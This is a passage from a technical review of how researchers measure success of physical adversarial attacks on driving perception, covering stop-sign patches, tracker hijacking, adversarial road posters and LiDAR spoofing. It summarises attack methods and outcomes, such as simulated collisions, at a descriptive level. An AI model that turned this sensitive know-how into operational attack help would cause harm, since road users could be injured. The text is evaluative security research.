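Zhao and colleagues partly account for this by also reporting the highest success rate in any 100 consecutive frames (3.3 seconds) filmed from more than 10 metres away. Outdoors, a hide attack on Faster R-CNN with reddish stickers succeeded in 31.2% of all frames but in 70% of the best 100, so its successes were concentrated in one part of the approach. However, choosing the best stretch afterwards makes any attack look stronger, even one whose successes are scattered at random.

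### Counting lost tracks

*ControlLoc* describes an attack on the tracker that targets a vehicle instead of a stop sign. A screen on the back of the vehicle shows an ordinary advertisement containing a few manipulated frames. In the detector's output, these frames hide the vehicle's correct box and create one of similar shape slightly to one side. The tracker links the new box to the vehicle's existing track and calculates that the vehicle is moving sideways. It continues to predict this movement after the manipulated frames end.

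Its success rule is also different, because an attempt succeeds if the tracker can no longer link the real vehicle's box to any existing track at the end of the attack. Under this rule, Ma, Wang and colleagues report an average success rate of 98.1% on recorded driving videos, with an average of 2.8 frames manipulated in successful attempts. They tested four detectors with four trackers on 40 clips, for a total of 640 attempts. If a clip had 60 frames and the attack manipulated three of them, the frame success rate would be only 5%, even though the tracker had lost the vehicle.

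They also argue that an attack on the detector alone must succeed in at least 98% of 60 consecutive frames to have a significant effect, a figure they take from an earlier study of trackers. The threshold depends on how long a tracker keeps an object that has disappeared, so 98% cannot apply generally. If a tracker deletes a track after ten missed frames, the attack needs to succeed in far fewer frames. Under the stopping rule in *AdROD*, a car can drive past a stop sign even if its detector finds the sign in every third frame.

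In road tests with the screen on a real car, the attack succeeded in 79% of attempts across five videos for each of 72 combinations of light, background and lateral position. Ma, Wang and colleagues then transferred the displaced tracks to a simulated car driven by Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system. In one scenario, the track of a roadside vehicle moves into the car's path and makes the car brake needlessly. In the other, the track of a vehicle in the car's path moves aside and the car hits the vehicle. They report rates of 82.9% for needless stops and 72.1% for collisions in their results section, but 96.3% and 72.5% in their abstract.

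These simulations began with a track that the attack had already displaced. If they used only the 79% of road-test attempts that succeeded, the chance that any attempt on the road leads to a collision or needless stop would be about 61% (0.79 × 0.775, using the average of 77.5% from the results section).

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in an earlier version of *ControlLoc*, used printed patches and ran each simulated condition 20 times. Without an attack, the car never collided or stopped needlessly. With the attack, the effect of speed depended on the scenario:

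| Speed | Needless stops | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 97.5% | 65% |
| 40 km/h | 85% | 77.5% |

The later version's explanation is that a slow car may reach the obstacle only after the false track has expired, leaving it time to detect the real vehicle and brake. A fast car may pass the roadside vehicle before the false track has moved into its lane. The danger from the same lost track can therefore vary with speed, which a tracker success rate does not measure. In 2024, the researchers still considered the effect on commercial vehicles such as Teslas an open question.

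### Comparing attacks at different distances

*L-HAWK* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares its average success rate of 91.9% at 50 metres with 59% at 7 metres for TPatch, an earlier attack. Both attacks use a patch designed to remain harmless until the attacker activates it. TPatch does this with sound that disturbs the camera's image stabilisation, and L-HAWK with a laser that produces coloured stripes in the image. The distances appear to be between the attacker's device and the camera, since TPatch is limited by the range of the sound, so they are not comparable with the distances between camera and sign that Zhao and colleagues used.

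Liu, Liu and colleagues describe the rise in success rate from 59% to 91.9% as a 56% improvement. That is the relative increase, and the absolute difference is 33 percentage points. The comparison supports the claim that L-HAWK works from farther away, but both attacks would have to be tested at the same distance to show how much better its patch is. L-HAWK also includes hiding, creating and mislabelling objects, as well as fooling image classifiers, which produce no boxes, so a single average may combine several definitions of success. The patch is supposed to affect only the chosen car, so its success rate with the laser off matters as much as its success rate with the laser on.

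Even for a single attack, the average success rate depends on where measurement begins. Starting 20 metres away, Wu and colleagues drove towards a stop sign with a printed patch. Without a defence, the patch had no effect between 20 and 12 metres. It succeeded in 78% of frames between 12 and 8 metres, in all frames between 8 and 4 metres, and in 46% between 4 metres and 1 metre. At constant speed, the average would be 45% over the whole approach, or 77% if recording began at 12 metres.

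This hide attack was therefore weakest at the distances where the stickers of Zhao and colleagues were strongest. Wu and colleagues suggest that it failed at long range because the camera could not capture the pattern in enough detail, and that it declined at very short range because close-ups were rare when they prepared the patch. A statement such as "hiding works better from afar" thus applies only to a particular patch and camera.

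On real roads, shadows and camera positions change between trials. *PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024) removes these differences with the driving simulator CARLA. It applies each attack's pattern to a three-dimensional model of a vehicle, person or traffic sign, then renders every attack with the same weather, sun position, camera distance and angle. The benchmark covers 23 attacks and 48 detectors, with more than 8,000 evaluations, but only three of the attacks target traffic signs. Each scene also has a clean version and one with random noise on the object, so an evaluator can separate the effect of the attack from that of an unusual surface.

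Their success rate is not a share of frames:

ASR = 1 − score under attack / clean score

The success rate is 1 minus the robustness ratio. If a detector's recall is 0.90 on clean objects, 0.80 with random noise and 0.50 under attack, the success rate is 11% for the noise and 44% for the attack. For physical attacks, Lian and colleagues recommend class-averaged recall rather than mAP. False detections do not affect recall, so it suits hide attacks but cannot show whether a poster has made the detector report a stop sign that isn't there.

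Rendering also skips the printer and the real camera. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, the outdoor hide attack on YOLOv3 succeeded in 73% of digitally composed images but only 53% of filmed frames. Indoors, the success rate against YOLOv3 rose slightly from 89% in digital images to 92.4% in filmed frames, while the rate against Faster R-CNN fell from 93% to 75.1%. Simulated success rates therefore can't be converted into real ones by a fixed factor, though a simulator is better for comparing attacks under equal conditions.

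### From missed frames to missed stops

In a closed-loop test, software drives the car using the detector's output, and the car's movements determine what the camera records next. Wu and colleagues evaluated AdROD, their defence against hide attacks, with such a test in CARLA. AdROD generates several randomly altered copies of a detector and combines their detections, because a patch that fools one copy may not fool the others. AdROD-I runs these copies on every frame. AdROD-II runs a single detector with a tracker and activates the copies only when a tracked object has suddenly disappeared for three frames.

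The simulated car has to halt at a stop line in front of a sign with an adversarial patch. There are three possible outcomes:

- **Safe stop:** the car halts completely before the line.
- **Marginal stop:** the car halts on the line or slightly beyond it.
- **Missed stop:** the car does not confirm the sign and does not brake for it.

Without a patch, the undefended car and both versions of AdROD stopped safely at every speed from 20 to 40 km/h. With the patch, the undefended car did much worse as its speed increased, while AdROD-I still stopped every time. AdROD-II missed stops only at 40 km/h, and only rarely, because the car passed the sign in too few frames for the tracker to start following it in time.

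Wu and colleagues also adjusted the patch's brightness to its surroundings, which weakens the attack. With 60% adjustment, compared with 50% in their main test, the undefended car still missed over half of its stops at 40 km/h. Even with full adjustment, it missed more than 10%. Neither version of AdROD missed a stop in these tests.

The main tests ran the detector 20 times per second. A busy computer may run it less often, so Wu and colleagues lowered this rate while keeping the car's controls at 20 updates per second. At speeds from 20 to 30 km/h, both versions of AdROD had almost no missed or marginal stops at any detector rate. At 40 km/h, AdROD-I still missed none, but AdROD-II had more missed and marginal stops at 5 to 10 detector updates per second. AdROD-II waits three frames, during which a car at 40 km/h travels 1.7 metres at 20 updates per second and 6.7 metres at 5. The undefended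 car's results depended mainly on its speed.

This result matters for AdROD-I because it processed only 5.4 frames per second on the Jetson AGX Xavier, a small computer for vehicles and robots. AdROD-II processed 68.7 frames per second without an attack and an average of 13.9 during one. A frame success rate measured on stored video does not reflect these delays.

The per-frame success rates from the outdoor test would not have predicted the missed stops in the simulation. Outdoors, the undefended detector could still find the sign from 20 to 12 metres away. A car at 40 km/h covers those 8 metres in 0.7 seconds, enough time for 14 updates. The stopping rule requires only three detections, so the car should have confirmed the sign before the patch took effect. In the simulation, the detector must have lost the sign earlier or found it later.

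When an outside group drove another vehicle at 20 km/h, two versions of the patch fooled the undefended detector in 71.9% and 75.9% of frames. AdROD reduced these rates to between 21.9% and 34.5%, still higher than the 2.5% for AdROD-I and 5.8% for AdROD-II in the first outdoor test. The rates for this vehicle match whole numbers of frames out of 32 and 29, so each may be based on about three seconds of video. Whether the remaining misses would have prevented a stop depends on whether they were scattered or consecutive.

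Wu and colleagues state that AdROD covers only attacks on real objects, not created ones such as phantom signs. None of their three outcomes covers braking at a sign that isn't there. A detector that reported stop signs everywhere would have no missed stops, so a complete test would also need to count needless stops. AdROD-II also cannot register a sign that the patch hides from the start, because there is no earlier track to lose.

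An attack with a high frame success rate may still cause no missed stops. *On the System-Level Effectiveness of Physical Object-Hiding Adversarial Attack in Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2022) tested two earlier stop-sign attacks, RP2 and FTE, in a closed loop at speeds common on roads with stop signs. In the early results, neither attack caused a collision, traffic violation or other system-level effect.

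Yet RP2 and FTE both do well against a detector alone. When Wu and colleagues added attacks digitally to photographs of stop signs, RP2 fooled the undefended detector in 70.1% of images, SysAdv in 72.8% and FTE in 85.1%. FTE was the strongest of the three by this measure, but it had no effect in Wang and colleagues' closed-loop simulation, while SysAdv made a car miss many of its stops in Wu and colleagues' simulation. The two simulations used different driving systems, so this is not a controlled comparison. One likely reason is that SysAdv is designed for the sign sizes that a camera records during real approaches, whereas RP2 gives equal weight to all sizes within a range.

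## Creating obstacles that do not exist: road posters and injected LiDAR points

A create attack leaves the evaluator with no real object to compare the detector's output with, so the evaluator must decide where a false object has to appear and how closely it has to fit to count, and must measure how often the detector reports one there without an attack. Wang, He and colleagues (2025) faced these choices in *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* when they tested AdvRoad, which uses a printed poster laid flat on the road. The poster resembles the road surface, so human drivers may overlook it, but a camera-based detector reports a vehicle on top of it.

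### How AdvRoad counts a created vehicle

AdvRoad targets 3D detectors that estimate objects' positions and sizes from camera images. Wang, He and colleagues trained a generator, a neural network that turns random numbers into pictures, to produce posters that look like road surfaces photographed from a drone and fool the detector. They then searched for the most effective poster for each test image. Both steps require full access to the detector.

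For the digital test, they took 1,000 images from nuScenes and inserted a poster 2 metres wide and 4 metres long at two positions in each. The posters lay 7 to 10 metres from the car, almost directly in front of it or behind it, and away from real objects. An attempt succeeds if the detector reports an object with a confidence above 0.1 and

distance from the object's centre to the poster's centre < d

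where d is 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 or 0.5 metres. The attack is meant to create a vehicle, but the published rule does not mention class, so a false pedestrian on the poster would apparently count too. The size and orientation of the box don't matter either. Wang, He and colleagues argue that any false obstacle near the poster could make a car react dangerously.

The following table shows success rates for six detectors, with the backbone of each in brackets. All columns except the last use a limit of 2 metres:

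| Detector | No poster | Random pattern | Photo of a vehicle | AdvRoad | AdvRoad, 0.5 m limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet (ResNet50) | 1.5% | 8.0% | 30.4% | 62.6% | 23.3% |
| BEVDet (Swin) | 1.2% | 1.7% | 25.7% | 60.2% | 28.8% |
| BEVDet4D (ResNet50) | 1.2% | 3.4% | 45.1% | 49.1% | 17.7% |
| BEVDet4D (Swin) | 1.2% | 1.4% | 23.4% | 39.1% | 15.7% |
| BEVFormer (ResNet50) | 1.4% | 1.4% | 6.3% | 44.5% | 8.2% |
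| BEVFormer (Swin) | 1.5% | 1.5% | 20.9% | 37.3% | 8.9% |

Changing only the distance limit changes the AdvRoad rates by a factor of two to five. With a limit of 2 metres, an object counts if its centre is anywhere between the front and back edges of the poster, while with a limit of 0.5 metres its centre must be near the middle.

The rates also depend on tailoring the poster to each image. On BEVDet with ResNet50, a randomly chosen poster from the trained generator succeeded in 23.4% of attempts, compared with 62.6% after the search. A real attacker could photograph the road in advance and adapt the poster, but the light and traffic would have changed by the time a car arrived.

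### Subtracting what happens without the attack

Suppose that 8% of clean scenes contain a false obstacle in the target zone, and that 30% of the same scenes contain one under attack. The raw success rate is 30%, but the attack adds only 22 percentage points:

Added rate = rate under attack − rate on clean data

If a detector reports false obstacles in 8 of 100 scenes before an attack and in 30 after it, the net increase is 22 scenes. If all eight original false obstacles remain, the attack has created obstacles in 22 of the other 92 scenes, or 24%. If the attack removes the false obstacles from those eight scenes, it has created new ones in 30 scenes. An evaluator can tell these cases apart only by comparing each scene with its clean version.

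A second control uses an ordinary poster in the same place to measure how much of the effect comes from the adversarial pattern. If the ordinary poster produces a false obstacle in 20% of scenes, the pattern accounts for 10 of the 22 added percentage points, and the presence of a poster accounts for the other 12.

On BEVDet with ResNet50, AdvRoad's raw rate is 62.6%, which is 61 points higher than with no poster, 55 higher than with the random pattern and 32 higher than with the photo of a vehicle. On BEVDet4D with the same backbone, AdvRoad's rate is only 4 points higher than the photo's. An attacker who knows nothing about that detector could therefore do almost as well by printing a photo of a vehicle, although drivers would be more likely to notice it.

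Wang, He and colleagues do not report a control with an ordinary picture of a road, but they did train one generator to imitate road surfaces without rewarding it for deceiving the detector. When they searched its output for the most deceptive poster in each scene, they reached 26.7%. Some innocent-looking road textures can evidently fool the detector, but the result does not show how often an ordinary one would.

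The clean control matters most for weak attacks. Wang, He and colleagues also tested posters on detectors the posters were not designed for. Posters designed for BEVFormer had success rates as low as 2.4% on detectors of the BEVDet family. Without a poster, those detectors report an object at the target in 1.2% to 1.5% of attempts, so the attack added only about one percentage point.

The clean rates are this low because the target zone is small. A circle of radius 2 metres covers 12.6 square metres, and one of radius 0.5 metres covers 0.8 square metres. An evaluator who accepted a false object anywhere in the scene would find many more on clean data, especially at a confidence threshold of 0.1. The image-level create rate of Chow and colleagues avoids counting these as successes by requiring more detections than on the clean image, but it does not check where the extra detections are.

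However, a target rule can miss dangerous errors. If the poster makes the detector report a vehicle 3 metres closer to the car, the attempt counts as a failure under every limit in the table, yet the car may brake harder. A zone covering the car's lane would fit the safety argument better than a circle around the poster.

AdvRoad counts each poster once, even if the detector reports three vehicles on it. This is reasonable when the danger is sudden braking, because one false obstacle in the lane is enough to cause it. A count of false objects is more informative for attacks meant to flood the driving software with detections.

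### The printed poster

Camera-based 3D detectors depend on the position and optics of the camera, so Wang, He and colleagues trained a new detector for their own camera before printing a poster. They obtained these results:

| Condition | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlit area | 170 of 344 | 49.4% |
| Shaded area | 78 of 276 | 28.3% |
| Wrinkled poster | 103 of 256 | 40.2% |
| Partly covered poster | 92 of 210 | 43.8% |
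| Indoors | 57 of 292 | 19.5% |

Light and colour appear to matter more than damage to the poster. Wang, He and colleagues explain in their supplement that AdvRoad needs accurate colours because its pattern closely resembles the road, while wrinkles usually only shift the position of the false object. They did not test the poster in rain or at night and expect it to perform poorly in those conditions.

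The physical test has no control, neither a bare road nor an ordinary poster. The low clean rates from nuScenes do not apply here because this test used a different detector in a different place. These results also lack the distance limit. The attempts are probably video frames, so, as with the stop signs, the rates do not show whether the false vehicle was detected for long enough to make a car brake.

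Against a detector with no defensive training, AdvRoad is also weaker than an earlier poster attack, AdvPoster, which had a 91% success rate on BEVDet with ResNet50. AdvPoster uses a single conspicuous pattern, and training the detector on images containing that pattern cut its success rate to below 2%. AdvRoad still succeeded about 20% of the time after the same kind of training.

### Adding points to a LiDAR scan

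A LiDAR calculates the distance to each surface from the time a laser pulse takes to return. An attacker can send laser pulses into the sensor, which registers them as real reflections. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) calls this technique spoofing.

Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds under the Principle of LiDARs*, simulated both hiding and creating on two detectors, PointPillars and SECOND, with scans from KITTI. They assumed an attacker who knows the detector and can add fewer than 100 points. To hide an object, they placed the points in the space above it. To create one, they placed them inside an empty box 10 metres ahead of the car. They made 100 attempts for each class:

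| Attack and detector | Pedestrian | Cyclist | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide, PointPillars | 100% | 100% | 84% |
| Hide, SECOND | 51% | 50% | 51% |
| Create, PointPillars | 22% | 42% | 29% |
| Create, SECOND | 99% | 99% | 18% |

PointPillars is easier to attack by hiding objects and SECOND by creating them, at least for pedestrians and cyclists. Yang and colleagues suspect that PointPillars is vulnerable to hiding because it divides space into vertical columns, so points above an object interfere with the column that contains it. They attribute the low rates for created cars to their own method, which starts with points scattered throughout the box, whereas a real car reflects the laser only from its surface. The 18% rate for SECOND may therefore be due to a poor attack rather than a robust detector.

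Yang and colleagues do not state what overlap or confidence makes an attack successful. They also report no clean control. Both detectors make errors on KITTI without any attack (average precision is 59.5% for PointPillars and 64.4% for SECOND), so they may have missed some of the 100 objects in each hide test even without the attack.

Later research tested whether attackers can place points so precisely. Earlier studies had used a single sensor model, the VLP-16. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) measured nine LiDARs from two generations. Some newer sensors randomise the timing of their pulses or give each pulse a recognisable signature. According to the survey *Navigating Threats* (2024), these features make it hard to inject points in a chosen shape, but attackers can still erase real objects with rapid laser pulses that need no synchronisation with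 the sensor. IoT World Today, a trade publication, also reported that the newer sensors effectively deterred false objects, while hiding real ones worked on both generations.

A create rate measured in simulation therefore shows how often the detector reports a false object, assuming the sensor accepts the injected points. For a car with a newer LiDAR, the chance of creating an object could be much lower than SECOND's 99% rate suggests, while the chance of hiding one may hardly change.

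### Overlap instead of distance

In *ATLAS*, Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026) simulated both attacks on nine newer detectors, using scans from the Waymo Open Dataset. To create a fake vehicle, they copied a real vehicle's points into another scene, usually 15 to 20 metres ahead of the car, and removed points that other objects would block. To hide a real vehicle, they deleted 90% to 100% of the points in a sector around it, based on measurements with real spoofing equipment.

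A create attack succeeds if a detection overlaps the intended box with an IoU of at least 0.7, and a hide attack succeeds if no detection overlaps the vehicle's true box by that much. For a vehicle 4 metres long and 2 metres wide, a box of the correct size passes if it is up to 0.7 metres too far forward or 0.35 metres too far to the side. A phantom vehicle reported 1 metre too far forward has an IoU of 0.6 and counts as a failed create attack, although it would pass the AdvRoad rule at 1.5 or 2 metres. A real vehicle reported with the same error counts as hidden, so the threshold raises the hide rate while lowering the create rate.

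These are the results for five of the detectors with the largest number of injected points (500 to 1,000, forming a vehicle that stands still on the road) and the widest deleted sector (60°):

| Detector | Clean mAP | Create rate | Hide rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 65.7 | 32% | 77% |
| LoGoNet | 68.6 | 37% | 68% |
| CenterPoint, four scans | 69.1 | 45% | 59% |
| MSF, eight scans | 74.4 | 54% | 54% |
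| PTT | 74.9 | 50% | 50% |

Detectors that score better on clean data tend to resist hide attacks better but create attacks worse. LoGoNet reported the phantom vehicle in 37% of cases, even though it also receives camera images, which do not show the vehicle. CenterPoint's mAP fell by only half a point under the same attack.

Zhang and colleagues think that a common training practice contributes to detectors' weakness against created objects. Developers often paste recorded objects into other scans to give a detector more examples, and this closely resembles the attack. The explanation is plausible, but Zhang and colleagues did not compare detectors trained with and without this step.

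The create rate also depends on how the phantom moves and on the confidence threshold. CenterPoint's rate fell from 32% to 10% when the false vehicle kept a constant distance from the car instead of standing still. For most detectors and settings, at least a fifth of the phantom detections had a confidence above 0.7. If exactly a fifth did, a create rate of 50% would fall to 10% in a car that used 0.7 as its threshold.

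### Created objects in ordinary photographs

In *APRICOT*, Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) designed 60 patches, each meant to make one of three detectors report an object of a chosen class, such as a person or a suitcase. Twenty volunteers took 1,011 photographs of the patches in public places, and Ma, Aldeen and colleagues used these photographs to test their defence.

A "fooling event" requires a detection with a confidence above 0.3, an IoU of at least 0.1 with the patch, and a box no more than twice as large as the patch's box. Several false objects on one patch count as one event. Braunegg and colleagues chose the low IoU threshold because a patch often produces many small boxes.

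The size limit excludes real objects behind the patch, such as a bench it rests on. Without the limit, a box ten times as large as the patch could count as a success. But the limit also excludes some genuine successes, such as a patch 25 cm wide that makes the detector report a full-sized car around it.

The required class makes a large difference, as these averages over all 60 patches show:

| Detector | Inserted digitally, any class | Inserted digitally, chosen class | Photographed, any class | Photographed, chosen class |
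|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 77% | 24% | 38% | 11% |
| SSD | 65% | 9% | 17% | 2% |
| RetinaNet | 76% | 27% | 31% | 4% |

Many of the false objects had little to do with the class the attacker chose. Detectors often reported square patches as kites, and round ones as kites or umbrellas. Braunegg and colleagues suspect that the bright colours are partly responsible. Ordinary coloured cards of the same shape might therefore also produce some fooling events, but the dataset doesn't include any as a control.

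### Why equal rates do not mean equal danger

Missing an obstacle can cause a collision, and detecting one that isn't there can cause needless braking or swerving. Braunegg and colleagues call false objects "just as dangerous" as missed ones, and Wang, He and colleagues consider the risks similar, but neither group measured the consequences on the road.

The harm from unnecessary braking depends largely on the traffic behind. At 50 km/h, a following driver who takes one second to react travels 14 metres before braking. If both vehicles brake equally hard, they will collide if the gap between them was shorter than that. On an empty road, the same false obstacle causes only an abrupt stop. Swerving can be worse, because it may take the car into oncoming traffic.

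Wang, He and colleagues point out that an attacker usually needs access to an object to hide it, for example to attach a patch to a vehicle. An attacker who wants to create a false obstacle can instead place a poster on an empty road, where it can affect every car that passes.

Suppose both attacks succeed against 60% of 1,000 passing cars. If one unnecessary stop in 100 leads to a rear-end collision, the poster causes six collisions. If the hidden object is a broken-down vehicle in the lane, and other sensors or the driver prevent half of the collisions, the hide attack causes 300. These accident rates are invented, but comparing the two dangers requires real accident rates as well as success rates.

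## Hi-ALPS: three robustness measures on six LiDAR detectors

Researchers who attack LiDAR detectors on stored scans have no accident data to weigh missed objects against false ones, so they report the errors directly. In *Hi-ALPS*, Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari (2025) calculated three measures for the same altered scans: a robustness ratio, a rate for lost objects and a rate for new ones. The measures do not always agree, partly because they cover different sets of objects.

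### Five levels of altered points

The study covers six pretrained detectors (Part-A², PointPillars, PointRCNN, PV-RCNN, SECOND and VoxSeT) and the validation scans of KITTI. Level 0 is the clean scan. At the other levels, a program alters the laser points on each object:

| Level | Change to the points |
|---|---|
| 1 | shift random points in random directions |
| 2 | shift random points towards the centre of the object's box |
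| 3 | shift the outermost points towards the centre |
| 4 | add or remove points at random |
| 5 | add points near the edges of the box, or remove the outermost points |

The order is based on the idea that a detector relies most on the outer points, because they define the object's outline. Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari altered 25% or 50% of the points on each object. They repeated each test three times because the changes are partly random, and the results differed by at most 3%.

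None of these changes requires knowledge of the detector's internal workings. When a detector fails against an optimised attack, it is hard to tell whether the detector is weak or the attack is strong. Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari argue that failure against a simple rule is evidence of a weak detector, especially as a person can still recognise the altered objects. However, they illustrate that people can recognise the objects with pictures of a scene and do not test human observers, and removing half of an object's points is a large change.

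The steps between the levels are also uneven. At level 1, a point can move by at most 1% of the box's diagonal, or about 5 cm for a car. At levels 2 and 3, it can move to the centre of the box, which may be 2 metres away. A drop in performance between levels 1 and 2 may come from the longer distance rather than the direction. For levels 4 and 5, the main results show either adding or removing points, whichever does more damage, while levels 1 to 3 have only one version each.

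### Lost and new detections

The first measure, the mAP ratio, is a robustness ratio: mAP on the altered scans divided by mAP on the clean scans. The other two compare the detector's output before and after the change. For a single scene:

FN_ASR = clean detections without a counterpart afterwards / all clean detections

FP_ASR = later detections without a clean counterpart / all later detections

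"FN" and "FP" stand for false negative and false positive. A counterpart must have an IoU of at least 0.7 for cars and 0.5 for pedestrians and cyclists, the KITTI thresholds from *Object Detection Evaluation 2012*. A class-blind version ignores the labels and requires an IoU of at least 0.5 for every object.

The two rates are closely linked. If a scene has b detections before the change and a afterwards, and m of them form pairs, then

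FN_ASR = 1 − m/b

FP_ASR = 1 − m/a

The two rates are equal whenever the number of detections stays the same. Suppose a detector reports ten cars, each 4 metres long, both before and after an attack. If four of the boxes move forward by 0.8 metres, their IoU with the earlier boxes falls to 0.67. Both rates are then 40%, although the detector has neither lost nor invented a car. Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari recognise a similar effect when they add points, because the detector may draw a larger box that no longer matches the earlier one.

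FP_ASR also rises more and more slowly as false objects accumulate, because it is a share of all detections. If ten real objects are still detected, a hundred false ones give a rate of 91% and two hundred give 95%.

Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari average each rate over all scenes to get the final figures. If a detector loses the only car in one scene and none of the 19 cars in another, the average FN_ASR is 50%, although the detector has lost only one car in 20. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, distinguish these two ways of counting wrong detections. They average over frames because their statistical method requires it, and note that this gives every frame the same weight.

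Scenes without detections need a separate rule. Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari define FN_ASR only for scenes with at least one clean detection, since otherwise nothing can disappear. FP_ASR is undefined when an attack removes every detection, because its denominator is then zero. Patel and Jung count an empty frame as having no wrong detections, so a system could meet a limit on errors by accepting almost no detections. They therefore also report the share of correct detections that the system keeps.

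### The same name for a different count

The name FP_ASR comes from Tu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, but their rate is a share of attacks:

FP ASR = attacks that produce at least one false object / all attacks

If each of ten attacked scenes keeps nine detections and gains one false object, the Hi-ALPS rate is 10% and Tu and colleagues' rate is 100%. If instead one scene gains 90 false objects and the other nine gain none, the Hi-ALPS rate is 9% and Tu and colleagues' rate is 10%.

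Tu and colleagues also use a stricter test, counting a detection as a new object only if its IoU with every annotated object is below 0.3 and it does not overlap any earlier detection. The boxes that moved forward by 0.8 metres would fail this test.

In their experiments, Tu and colleagues simulated an object with an adversarial shape and pattern on the roof of a vehicle. The detector combined LiDAR with camera images, and each vehicle was a separate test. They used KITTI and XENITH, a larger driving dataset, and included objects with a random shape and pattern as a control:

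| Dataset and roof object | Detected vehicles lost | Attacks with a false object |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI, random | 5.68% | 2.01% |
| KITTI, adversarial | 32.76% | 4.38% |
| XENITH, random | 5.06% | 4.15% |
| XENITH, adversarial | 43.15% | 11.77% |

On KITTI, the random object caused almost half as many false-object successes as the adversarial one, but only about a sixth as many misses. Level 1 is the closest equivalent to the random object in Hi-ALPS, but its shifts are too small to serve as a control for levels 2 and 3.

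Separate rates for lost vehicles and false objects also showed that a defence can reduce one far more than the other. When Tu and colleagues trained the detector on attacked data and added a step that filters noise from its image features, the share of lost vehicles on XENITH fell from 43.15% to 3.57%, but the false-object rate fell only from 11.77% to 7.53%.

### What the altered scans did to the detectors

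When half of each object's points were altered, level 1 had little effect on any of the six detectors in Hi-ALPS. The mAP ratio fell to around 75% at level 2 and was below 50% for all six at level 5. PointRCNN and PV-RCNN tended to keep the largest share of their clean mAP. Pedestrians were the most vulnerable class, probably because so few laser points fall on them.

A higher level is not always a harder test. With a quarter of the points altered, the ratio fell until level 3, but then rose for Part-A² and barely changed for PV-RCNN and SECOND. For the other three detectors, it was higher at level 5 than at level 4.

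In a further test at level 3, Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari also altered points in the area around each object. The mAP ratio fell for all six detectors, but neither FN_ASR nor FP_ASR increased for Part-A² or PointRCNN. This can happen because the mAP ratio depends on agreement with human annotations and on the order of the confidence scores, while the two rates depend only on agreement with the detector's earlier boxes.

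The three repetitions measure only the variation caused by the random alterations, not how much the results would vary on other streets. Scans from one continuous recording are not independent, and neither are video frames of a stop sign. When Patel and Jung counted recordings instead of frames, neither KITTI nor nuScenes had enough recordings to show that a detector met any of the error limits they tested.

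### Clean scans and missing labels

On clean scans there is no earlier output to compare with, so Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari compared the detections with KITTI's annotations. The last two columns are class-blind:

| Detector | mAP | Annotated objects missed | Detections without an annotated object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-A² | 73.96 | 0.111 | 0.632 |
| PV-RCNN | 72.39 | 0.107 | 0.523 |
| VoxSeT | 71.22 | 0.109 | 0.690 |
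| PointRCNN | 71.19 | 0.154 | 0.393 |
| SECOND | 68.50 | 0.110 | 0.706 |
| PointPillars | 66.68 | 0.115 | 0.756 |

Part-A² has the best mAP and PV-RCNN has the lowest miss rate, though five of the six miss rates are within one percentage point of each other. PointRCNN has by far the fewest false detections but the most misses.

These false-detection rates are high partly because the confidence threshold of 0.1 lets through many weak detections, which may hardly affect mAP. PointRCNN may simply give fewer weak detections a score above 0.1.

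The threshold also affects the results under attack. A car detection whose confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.15 does not count as lost, but a detection that falls from 0.11 to 0.09 does.

Missing labels also cause apparent errors. A LiDAR scan covers the full circle around the car, but KITTI's annotators labelled only objects visible in the front camera's image. Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari blame this for the high false-detection rates. If a detector finds three labelled cars in front and seven real but unlabelled cars elsewhere, 70% of its detections count as false. A worse detector that finds the same three labelled cars but misses five of the unlabelled ones looks more reliable, because only 40% of its detections count as false.

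Other researchers avoid the problem by using only the part of the scan that the camera covers, as *Vehicle Detection from 3D Lidar Using Fully Convolutional Network* (2016) and *AFDet* (2020) describe. The Waymo Open Dataset has labels all around the car. Cropping may not remove every unlabelled object, however. Patel and Jung show a supposedly wrong detection in a KITTI frame and note that the box may contain a real object that nobody labelled.

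KITTI's official scoring also does not count detections as false if they are very small or lie in areas that the annotators marked "don't care". An evaluator who calculates a separate error rate has to apply the same exceptions, or the rate will cover different objects from the official AP.

The pedestrian results suggest such a mismatch. Part-A² has an AP of 60% for pedestrians, so it must find roughly 60% of them or more, because precision cannot exceed 100%. Yet its miss rate is 81%, which would mean it finds only 19%. The two figures must cover different pedestrians or weight them differently. Averaging by scene could contribute, and so could counting distant or partly hidden people whom the official scoring leaves out.

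Missing labels affect FN_ASR and FP_ASR less under attack, because the reference is the detector's own clean output. An unlabelled car detected behind the vehicle has a counterpart in that output as long as its box stays in place. But the reference also includes false alarms, as in the TOG formula, and there may be many at a threshold of 0.1. Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari consider whether a high FN_ASR could therefore mean that the attack improved the output by removing false alarms. They think this unlikely because mAP falls too. The fall in mAP shows that the detectors got worse on labelled objects, but not what share of the lost detections were correct. Counting only clean detections that match an annotated object would show that share, at least within the camera's view.

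### A different test for each detector

Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari altered only the objects that each detector had found in the clean scan, and used that detector's predicted boxes to select the points. A detector that finds more objects therefore faces more attacks. The extra objects are often difficult ones, such as distant cars with few laser points.

For example, detector A finds eight nearby cars, and detector B finds the same eight and two distant ones. After the attack, both lose two of the nearby cars, and B also loses the distant ones:

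| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Cars found in the clean scan | 8 | 10 |
| Cars found after the attack | 6 | 6 |
| FN_ASR | 25% | 40% |

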